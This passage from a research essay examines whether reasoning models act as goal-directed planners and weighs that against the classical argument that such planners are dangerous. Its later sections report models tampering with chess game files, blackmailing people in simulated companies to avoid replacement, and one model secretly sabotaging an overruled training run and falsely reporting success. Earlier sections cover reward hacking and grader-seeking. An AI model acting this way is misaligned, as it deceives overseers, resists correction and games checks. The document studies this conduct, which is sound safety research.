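A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader's preference more than the rival's. If the model uses the compact style 70% of the time when the grader favours it and 20% when the rival does, the gap is 50 percentage points. The rival is necessary because earlier trials described only one party's taste, and they failed when the models treated that taste as shared by everyone else.

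To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to four checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

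The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. After reading that the grader rewards finishing while leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

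The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the task alone can't explain the difference. A general liking for whatever the documents praise can't explain it either, because each set praised both sides equally. The documents about graders might have been more persuasive in some unnoticed way, but that wouldn't easily explain why their effect grew during training. For these checkpoints and tasks, the best-supported of the four candidate objectives is what a grader would reward.

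One of the published traces also shows how the objective can seem to change when it hasn't. The late checkpoint recalls leadership's rule about broken commitments and considers admitting that it can't finish, in case the test is about honesty. Then it reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail that answer, and it breaks the promise. It judges both options by whether they would pass, and only its prediction of which one will pass changes.

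Højmark and colleagues picked that trace as an illustration, and models don't always write such things down. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader it never mentioned. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so that model was using the representation.

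These results leave open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or because approval protects some lasting goal, and Højmark and colleagues expressly don't distinguish the two. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model's target might stay fixed within each setting but differ between settings. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user's feelings when it chats.

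### How hard models pursue the task they are given

If the task in the prompt were the whole objective, a model would use all its relevant abilities on it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a version of Blocksworld where blocks have different heights. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is off by around 10%. In one task, it must build the tallest possible two-block tower.

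The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only job, and calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as well during the full task. With $R$ for the height of the tower, goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

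The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. When there are five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but whose towers averaged 16.5 cm would score (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.6. The formula separates effort from ability, since a model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

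Most models fell short, taking fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them, so its evaluation of the plan did not change what it did.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them.

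A model with a low score may still have a target. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that models may also have learned in training to keep their outputs short. A model that balanced building tall towers against keeping its outputs short could be perfectly consistent and still score 0.6. The models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier. The researchers tried some that reason at length, but these kept making up the environment's replies, so we can conclude little about reasoning models from the results.

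In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred an objective from a model's behaviour. They had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. From its moves and activations, they estimated how much it valued each position. They made separate estimates for moves it made after reasoning and moves they forced it to make immediately.

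The estimated values predicted 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% without it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Moves after reasoning were also closer to the best available move according to those values. So reasoning makes the model behave more as if it had one set of preferences, though more than half of its moves still don't fit. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately for moves with and without reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes the model follow preferences it already had more closely.

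They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. These changes aren't evidence that the objective changed, since the preferred move can change while the objective stays the same.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model had a stable target that differed from the right one, its mistakes should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts, so that

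$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 24. A model that always answers 20 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 20 half the time and 28 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average is correct, so the error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

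They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. When they split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was similar in both, but errors in the longer half were more incoherent, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. They conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail by being inconsistent than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

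This is weaker evidence of a stable target than it sounds, because a system can hold one target and miss it in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues demonstrate this themselves with networks they trained to imitate, step by step, a program that minimises a simple mathematical function. The program had the same kind of objective in every example. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

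Consistent errors don't prove that a model has a goal either. A model that always misreads IV has a bias, but that doesn't mean it is trying to get Roman numerals wrong. Bias is also defined only relative to a known correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks that have one. They think the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

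They also argue that training won't easily produce a system that optimizes one fixed objective, because such systems are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of this kind. But that rarity is weak evidence about what training will select, since systems that do arithmetic correctly are also vanishingly rare, and training gets close enough to those.

One of their examples is better evidence on whether a model has a lasting goal. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. A model with a settled preference about disconnection should respond more consistently, whether it states the preference or hides it. But this is a single example from a 2025 model, and what a model says about disconnection may not match what it would do.

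A lasting goal should also show up as a pattern across unrelated tasks. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that learning one misaligned behaviour gives little reason to expect a second serving the same goal, unless the system has organised its strategies around an explicitly represented objective. The closest thing to such a pattern in these experiments is the late o3 checkpoint's tendency to side with the grader on both coding style and broken promises.

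## What does the classical danger argument need from a planner?

The argument that planners are dangerous is older than reasoning models, and its proponents don't all have the same kind of system in mind. Some versions require a system that keeps the same objective across settings, while others require only a single search that goes far enough, no matter who runs it. The late o3 checkpoint, which followed its grader in two quite different kinds of task, is at least some evidence of the first kind of system.

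### Eight premises

Written out in full, the argument has eight premises. Five of them use one of the six criteria, shown in brackets.

1. Some of the plans that the system considers would harm people. (Alternatives)
2. It works out what each plan would lead to. (Lookahead)
3. It rates the results against an objective. (Scoring)
4. It carries out the plan with the highest rating. (Decisive use)
5. The objective leaves out or misstates something people care about.
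6. The system keeps this objective in situations that its training didn't include. (Fixed target)
7. Gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and similar steps help to achieve most objectives.
8. The system is capable enough, and has enough access to the world, for such a plan to work.

If all eight are true, the system will probably carry out a harmful plan at some point, and it will have a reason to get around anyone who tries to stop it.

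The classical danger argument does not require a planner to backtrack. A system that always found the highest-rated plan on its first attempt would be at least as dangerous as one that restarted twenty times.

Premises 5, 7 and 8 concern the objective and the world, so a trace could meet every criterion without establishing whether they are true. Premise 5 doesn't require a sinister goal. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models as planners for robots. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.3%. Larger models completed more tasks safely, mainly because they planned better rather than because they avoided danger better. A model can be very good at reaching the stated goal and still give too little weight to what happens on the way.

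Premise 7 is known as instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on it to argue that the content of a goal hardly matters. On this view, even an agent with a harmless goal is dangerous if it is competent enough to see that it must remove some standing threat to the goal in order to secure it.

### A network with the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a network that searches for the wrong thing. In their example, which is similar to the maze with the green arrow, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to aim for anything red. In a maze with blue doors, it may then go efficiently to red objects that aren't doors.

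This version needs alternatives, scoring and decisive use, because Hubinger and colleagues include all three in their definition of an optimizer. Their definition doesn't mention lookahead, but they are most concerned about searches that extend to the real world, where finding effective actions would usually require predicting their effects.

This version of the argument also needs a target that lasts from training into use. If the agent worked out afresh in each maze what it was supposed to reach, the change of colour would do no harm. In the argument's worst case, deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective. This makes sense only if the objective also covers what happens after the current task.

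### A search for powerful plans

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) retells a conversation with John Wentworth about a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had been trying to explain. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Most of those acquire them in ways that are bad for people, because a plan that respects everything people value takes far more detail to specify than one that simply gets results.

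Suppose an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, then supplies a plan from the list. Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and discard the harmful ones. But the researcher might not recognise the harmful ones, and would have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that decides.

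In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as having a common structure. If $R(x)$ is the result of doing $x$, and $S$ is a function that scores results, the problem is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x S(R(x))$$

The formula includes alternatives, lookahead and scoring, but it doesn't specify what does the searching. That could be one network, a program that calls a network many times, or a company whose staff ask a model for ideas and pick the best. Decisive use comes last, because somebody has to act on the answer. The objective has to stay the same only during the search, so the same system could search for something quite different the next day.

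Yudkowsky later told a reader to understand the work a powerful system does before asking what kind of engine does it. If that is right, a whole arrangement of people and machines could meet the criteria even if the model alone does not.

Keeping the oracle separate from an agent may also be harder than it sounds. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, points out in the comments on Raemon's post that nobody could write down a complete plan for a programme of biological experiments. The plan would quickly become enormous, because it would need a next step for every possible result of every experiment. A plan of manageable length therefore has to include something that keeps reasoning as the results come in.

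### Planning towards broad goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) restate the argument for systems that learn first from large amounts of data and then from rewards. They describe a trained model as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes.

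PlaNet, an agent from 2018, plans explicitly. One part predicts the next state and another predicts the reward. The agent generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the expected rewards. A single network could do something similar implicitly. Ngo and colleagues don't take a firm position on how much existing networks do this, and claim only that it will become much more common.

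Better lookahead can make a system more harmful. If PlaNet's reward predictions are systematically wrong, improving its predictions of the next state will make it better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about broad goals, meaning goals that apply over long periods, on large scales, to many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even fetching coffee gives a robot a reason to survive, but only until the coffee arrives. A goal that extends over decades gives it a reason to keep gathering resources and allies throughout that time.

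Broad goals could arise without anyone intending them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from English examples to follow instructions, and then also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, a goal with no time limit may be easier to represent than one with a limit.

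Two hypothetical models with the same wrong goal, differing only in how far ahead they look, show why time matters to the classical danger argument. The first cares only about immediate results. It acts on its goal during training and earns low rewards, so training changes it until it behaves as intended. The second plans over a longer period. It does what training rewards, so its goal survives and it can act on that goal later, which makes it more dangerous.

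The three versions therefore need different things:

| Criterion | Wrong inner objective | Search for powerful plans | Broad internal goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Yes | Yes, somewhere in the process | In effect |
| Scoring | Yes, by an explicit objective | Yes, by a person or a machine | Yes, though the goal can be implicit |
| Lookahead | Not by definition, but usually for harm in the real world | Yes, somewhere in the process | Yes |
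| Backtracking | No | No | No |
| Decisive use | Yes | Somebody must act on the result | Yes |
| Fixed target | From training into use | For one search | Over long periods and many tasks |

If a model takes a new objective from every prompt and keeps nothing from earlier ones, the first and third versions of the argument are much weaker. The second isn't, because it requires only one search for a way to achieve a difficult goal. But that search has to be powerful, so it matters how powerful a search the model performs when it selects a trace.

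### How much selection is there in a trace?

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut a set of possibilities in half. Choosing the best of $N$ equally likely candidates takes

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

Picking the best of five options within a trace is therefore about 2.3 bits of selection. Picking the top-ranked of 1,000 whole traces, as OpenAI did with o1 on the AIME, is about 10 bits.

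Choosing among five options yields less than 2.3 bits if the trace's evaluations are unreliable. If the model picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, its choice carries about 0.55 bits of information about which option was best. If the evaluations have no effect on the choice, it carries no such information.

On the other hand, small choices add up. Twenty reliable choices, each among five options, come to about 46 bits, enough to pick out one sequence among 95 trillion. Treating this as selection for a good plan assumes that the model scores each step by how much it helps the whole plan. If it chooses steps because they look neat or familiar, the 46 bits pick out a sequence of such steps, which may not be a good plan.

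Most of the selection may happen before a trace begins, because training determines which options the model generates. Scores on the AIME give a rough estimate of how much. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and picking the right answer takes about 10 bits of selection. At the start of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 15.6% of the questions correctly, which accounts for 7.3 of those bits. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 77.9%, which adds 2.3 bits, about as much as choosing among five options. This estimate treats all the questions as equally hard, and it can't fully separate training from search because the trained model's score includes the effect of any search in its traces.

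Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to predict when training will leave the selecting to the model. Let $P$ be the total number of bits of selection that training provides, $K$ the number of situations that each need a different strategy, and $x$ the number of bits that the model itself applies in each one. If it costs $f(x)$ bits of training to build a model that can do this, the selection available in each situation is

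$$\frac{P - f(x)}{K} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and each bit of searching ability takes 20 bits of training, so that $f(x) = 20x$. With 10 situations, it is best to put all the training into ready-made strategies, which gives 100 bits for each situation. With 100 situations, ready-made strategies would get only 10 bits each, while a model that searches can apply 50 bits to each situation.

Users ask reasoning models for almost anything, so the formula suggests that training should favour search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the formula makes many questionable assumptions. One is that no strategy works in more than one situation, but unstacking all the blocks first works for many Blocksworld problems. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that the programs gradient descent finds are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe.

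The danger of a given amount of selection depends on which plans the model proposes. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans it proposes is harmful but scores higher than any harmless plan. If it compares five plans, there is a 0.5% chance that it picks a harmful one. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 63%. But if training has raised the share of such plans to one in ten, comparing just five gives a 41% chance. A short list of options in a reasoning trace is therefore reassuring only if the model rarely proposes such plans.

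The same point weakens Wentworth's claim that most plans that work are bad for people. One reader objected that whether this is true depends on how the plans are expressed. If the only possible output is a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient, a mixture that seizes power would have to contain something like tiny robots, with an enormous number of coordinated parts. Such mixtures are probably a tiny share of those that cure cancer. A plan written in words can call for a powerful agent in one sentence. But a language model has learned from human text, so it mostly proposes the sort of plans that people write down, rather than picking at random from everything that can be written. Wentworth's claim becomes more plausible when nothing people have written would work and the search has to go well beyond human writing.

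### Harm without search

A controller, in Abram Demski's sense, can be powerful without comparing any options. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no obvious representation of a target. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that such a controller is just as concerning as a system that searches, if it's equally effective.

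Gradations also describes a range of methods with no clear point where search ends. The range starts with a program that tries every possible strategy, followed by programs that use rules of thumb to try fewer. Methods such as binary search come next, and they still try possibilities but exploit the structure of the problem. Calculus can then give an answer directly, without repeated trials. Decision trees follow, which do a little computation, and the range ends with lookup tables, which only store answers. Demski would rather worry about all of these methods than draw a line between them.

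Demski also considers the objection that a network has no reason to store effective strategies for an objective that training never rewarded. But a network can't store a separate response for every situation, so it has to compress what it learns, and a compressed strategy may generalize wrongly to new situations. The network could also store its knowledge of the goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by direct calculation. It would then have a goal and use it without comparing plans.

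When Ngo pointed out that this seems to include every competent system, Demski decided to exclude those that are completely myopic. A system that only answers the current question isn't steering the world in any direction, even if some of its answers are bad. This exclusion brings back something like the fixed-target criterion, but without involving search.

Demski's comparison holds only for systems that are equally effective, and it's doubtful that they would stay equally effective in new situations. If engineers try a new way of shutting a system down, a system that searches can look for a response immediately, while a controller can respond only if its existing strategies happen to cover the case. Hubinger and colleagues give this ability to adapt as a reason why training would favour search. Demski accepts part of this in *Selection vs Control*, which suggests that a controller without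 search might be severely misaligned but wouldn't carry out an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop doing so.

So a system can cause harm without search, but some of the worst kinds of harm probably require it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds that a system isn't safe just because the assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues don't hold for it. Demski regards their arguments as illustrations of how a problem could arise, so it could still arise in other ways.

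### An oracle that writes a program

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac makes a different case against concentrating on search. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, someone has built a text-predicting model that is smart but has no memory or wants and cannot think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online, and the user asks for a better way.

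This time the model writes a short program that prompts a copy of the model to list some ideas and write code for each one, then runs all of that code. The model can write this program without having ambitions, as long as it recognises that models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas at once might get more paperclips.

In the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had. The program could have crashed or placed a few annoying orders. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to coordinate them, and another might have improved that code, until the programs together formed a powerful system that nobody had designed. Veedrac attributes this danger to how good the model is at answering. A sufficiently good answer to a hard question can be dangerous,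 and an agent is just one of the effective things an answer might call for.

Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's emphasis on search, but in the story training searched for the model, and the programs search for paperclips. Only the model itself doesn't search, and even it, as Veedrac says, had some idea of what the program would do. So the story better supports the claim that search can happen outside the model than the claim that no search is needed. The least supported step is from a crude script to a powerful system, which the story just asserts.

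The user can prevent the harm by not running the program. That protection has since weakened, because coding agents run much of the code they write without a person reading it first.

### Training on answers

Soon after o1 appeared, Demski argued that its training made language models less safe than they might have been. The argument doesn't depend on whether o1's chain of thought is a search. Earlier models mostly imitated people, and so picked up human concepts well enough to avoid absurd misunderstandings. If someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't count killing every living thing as a success.

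Demski worries that these borrowed concepts may not survive heavy optimization. Reinforcement learning on answers strengthens whatever makes rewarded answers more likely. It might improve the model's readable reasoning, or teach the model to prompt itself through patterns that no reader would notice. The more of this training a model gets, the more important it is to reward exactly the right thing.

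One reader objected that a model that reasons aloud could be safer than the alternatives if its words stay faithful to what it does. Another said that o1's training rewarded correct answers to questions, not results in the world, so it would not have rewarded a harmful plan. A third said that chess programs also learn from a win or a loss at the end of a long game, but have not attempted a takeover. Demski replied that language models deal with the real world far more than chess programs do, so similar skill at finding effective moves would matter more.

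Some later evidence favours Demski. The o3 checkpoints learned during training to follow what a grader would reward, even when this made them less honest. The second objection has also weakened, since developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks in which models act through software tools. But the worry is about the direction of training, so it doesn't predict how much reinforcement learning is too much.

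### Why chess engines are safe

A chess engine meets all six criteria. It compares moves, predicts the replies, scores the resulting positions, returns to earlier positions to try something else, plays the move that comes out best, and pursues the same objective in every game. It's also harmless, and doesn't resist being switched off or interfere with its opponent outside the game.

Garrett Baker, in the comments on Raemon's post, attributes this to the small size of the engine's world. The programmers can describe every possible position, so they can state exactly what counts as winning, and the engine can't consider anything that isn't a legal move. Baker thinks the environment has to be small enough for people to state the goal accurately, and the system must not be able to work out that a larger environment exists.

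Another commenter, Martin Randall, shows what happens without the second condition. Someone asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle tells them to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid and then come back for another plan. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair and loses as gracefully as possible.

*The Veto Variable* quotes an older warning by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself. The robot may have the same objective as the engine, but its plans, unlike the engine's, can include the off switch. So a system can meet the six criteria without being dangerous, and the engine doesn't satisfy premises 1 and 8.

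A reasoning model has information about off switches and affairs, so Baker's assurance about an engine doesn't apply to it. But having that information doesn't mean using it in a plan. If the task is to make 24 from four numbers and the model can only write an answer, there is very little a harmful plan could gain or do. The danger grows as the task involves more of the world and the model has more ways to act on it.

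### Planners that don't chase the highest score

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions premise 4. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. One child comes to value those things. A second child instead learns to make plans that his mother will rate highly. As long as she is smarter than the second child, the two children act alike. Once he is smarter than she is, he can find plans that impress her without doing any work. The first child has no reason to look for such plans, even if he would be just as good at finding them.

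A planner that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one resembles the second child. No rating method is perfect, so some of those plans will get very high ratings because of the method's flaws. But a sensible agent can consider the consequences of choosing plans this way, as well as those of carrying out a particular plan. It would foresee that such a search leads to plans that fool it, and would choose plans differently. People do this routinely. Someone choosing a birthday present thinks of a few things their friend might like, and doesn't search for the object that would most excite their own imagination.

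This is a good reason to doubt that every planner is dangerous, and it fits the traces researchers have seen, in which models usually consider a handful of fairly sensible options. But training may produce a planner like the second child, as it seems to have done to some extent with the late o3 checkpoint that judged its options by whether the grader would pass them.

The other reply is that training can favor behavior that exploits flaws in a rating, even when the model isn't looking for them. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human raters rewarded it because it looked like grasping. The robot only had to do this by accident now and then for the rewards to make it more frequent, so it didn't need to look for a way to fool anyone.

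### How hard does the task have to be?

Ngo doubts that searching for powerful plans is dangerous in general. In the comments on Raemon's post, Ngo replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. Wentworth's argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guesses that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. The danger must therefore depend on something about the task that Wentworth's argument leaves out.

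Ngo accepts that an extremely powerful optimizer would be dangerous whatever its task. The practical question is how agentic the first AI able to do a given task will be. Evolution selected people strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for science, so an AI might surpass us at science yet be much less inclined to seek power, or much worse at it.

One commenter answered that danger depends on how difficult the task is and how closely it involves the real world. A company that has to outwit its competitors needs a system that can outwit people, and such a system might notice that it could outwit its owners as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, suggested asking whether it would be easier to solve the problem directly or to gain power first, and he expects gaining power first to be easier for most things worth doing. Ngo replied to the commenter that this answer doesn't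 establish at what point a system becomes dangerous, and Mowshowitz's answer doesn't either.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might safely prove a single hard theorem. That would be little evidence that a system could safely cure cancer or run a company, because a system can do mathematics without dealing with anyone who might get in its way.

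### Several goals at once

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that AI models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. If that's right, premise 6 is wrong about current models, and the first and third versions of the argument lose some of their support. The finding that models' errors become less consistent as they reason for longer fits this view, though a system with a fixed goal can also fail in many different ways.

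Having many motives largely doesn't affect a model's search for powerful plans, since the model can still search hard for one thing when someone asks it to. Ngo and colleagues already expect models to learn several goals, some good and some bad, and they hope that the good ones will prevent serious harm.

They also explain why that might fail. Suppose a model has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it's good at inventing ways to make money, some of them will probably count as honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. This matters more as the model considers more schemes. If its sense of honesty wrongly accepts one dishonest scheme in 100, a model that thinks of five such schemes will usually reject them all, while a model that thinks of 1,000 will accept about ten and can then choose the most profitable.

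## Which criteria are met when a reasoning model chooses a harmful means?

In several experiments, reasoning models chose an improper scheme and wrote down their reasons. They tampered with a chess game, blackmailed someone in a simulated company, and cheated on coding tasks. These models resemble the planner in the danger argument more than a model solving a number puzzle does, because they had tools and some of their options were harmful.

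### Winning at chess by changing the board

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they had no realistic chance of beating. Fortune (2025) reports that the models entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and could also use it to change the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 tampered with the game without suggestion from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which aren't reasoning models, did so only when the researchers prompted them to.

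*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the study's revised figures from August 2025. The model o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 games. The later model o3 tampered in 88% of its games and never won one fairly.

Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes what o1-preview wrote during a chess game it was losing. The model wrote that it needed to "completely pivot" its approach and that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position so that Stockfish resigned.

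The model followed the wording of its goal but dropped a condition that people usually take for granted. This is a small example of the danger argument's fifth premise, since the objective left out something its writer presumably cared about. Stockfish was playing to win the same game but had no way to cheat, as Garrett Baker's explanation of why chess engines are safe implies.

The results don't show how o3 came to prefer tampering. It had no realistic chance of winning fairly, so comparing the two options would have led it to tamper almost every time. But a learned habit of looking for loopholes would produce the same results. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* suggests reinforcement learning as a possible cause, because this training rewards whatever achieves the specified result.

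### Blackmail with few other options

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models as agents in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, described by Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the model reads company emails and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so a model doesn't need training on long chains of thought to blackmail someone.

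The researchers wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". But they also said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch said the team went through hundreds of prompts, adding details until the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was close. Each detail ruled out an alternative. The models still found a few variations, such as telling the executive's wife or forwarding the emails to all staff. In the original test of Opus 4, the researchers also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses, so they had asked for some of the lookahead.

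Macar and colleagues tested which sentences in such traces affect the decision. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and had the model rewrite the rest of the trace 100 times from each sentence. Models often bring a deleted idea back later, so the researchers kept deleting it until it stayed out. They measured a sentence's importance by how much its absence changed the outcomes, which ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance:

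$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ absent}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\,\big]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a score of 0.002 would be roughly the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from noticing leverage and forming a plan, and that remarks about survival are more like justifications added afterwards.

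The result for survival is more convincing than the result for plans. A trace with no blackmail plan is very unlikely to end in blackmail, so plans are almost bound to score as important on this measure. The score doesn't show why the model formed the plan.

The experiment with inserted sentences is better evidence on decisive use, because it shows that what a model writes about its options can change which one it takes. In some cases, inserting sentences the model had written that expressed doubt, or mentioned another option or a consequence, eliminated the harmful behaviour.

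Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in these blackmail tests, so the 2025 rates don't describe its current models.

### Acting in secret because colleagues would object

A more recent trace contains a clearer comparison of options. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's representations of introspection through training. According to the message history, Gemini had objected that the trained model might no longer be able to withdraw its consent. The project leader had overruled Gemini and restricted its right to post.

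Gemini considered cancelling the training run, but predicted that its colleagues would notice and "would likely simply restart it". It decided to "intervene subtly" instead. It made the run appear normal but have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about the run.

In the trace, the model names two means to the same end, predicts how people would respond to the first, and rejects it for that reason. This matches the danger argument, in which a capable planner is expected to predict how people would respond to an open move and avoid that response.

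Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly in one of 20 runs, and the ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many of them intervened without permission but told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini.

The paper doesn't report a test of whether the prediction about colleagues caused the secrecy. Such a test could change the message history so that colleagues had always respected a cancelled run. If Gemini then cancelled openly, the written prediction probably contributed to its choice. If it acted secretly just as often, the prediction probably made little difference.

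### Cheating on coding tasks

The third kind of behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured this with 20 small Python tasks, such as converting a Roman numeral. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass them all. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or if its final program passed the contradictory test.

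Cheating rates vary widely between models and between tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least once, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), according to a Chinese report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

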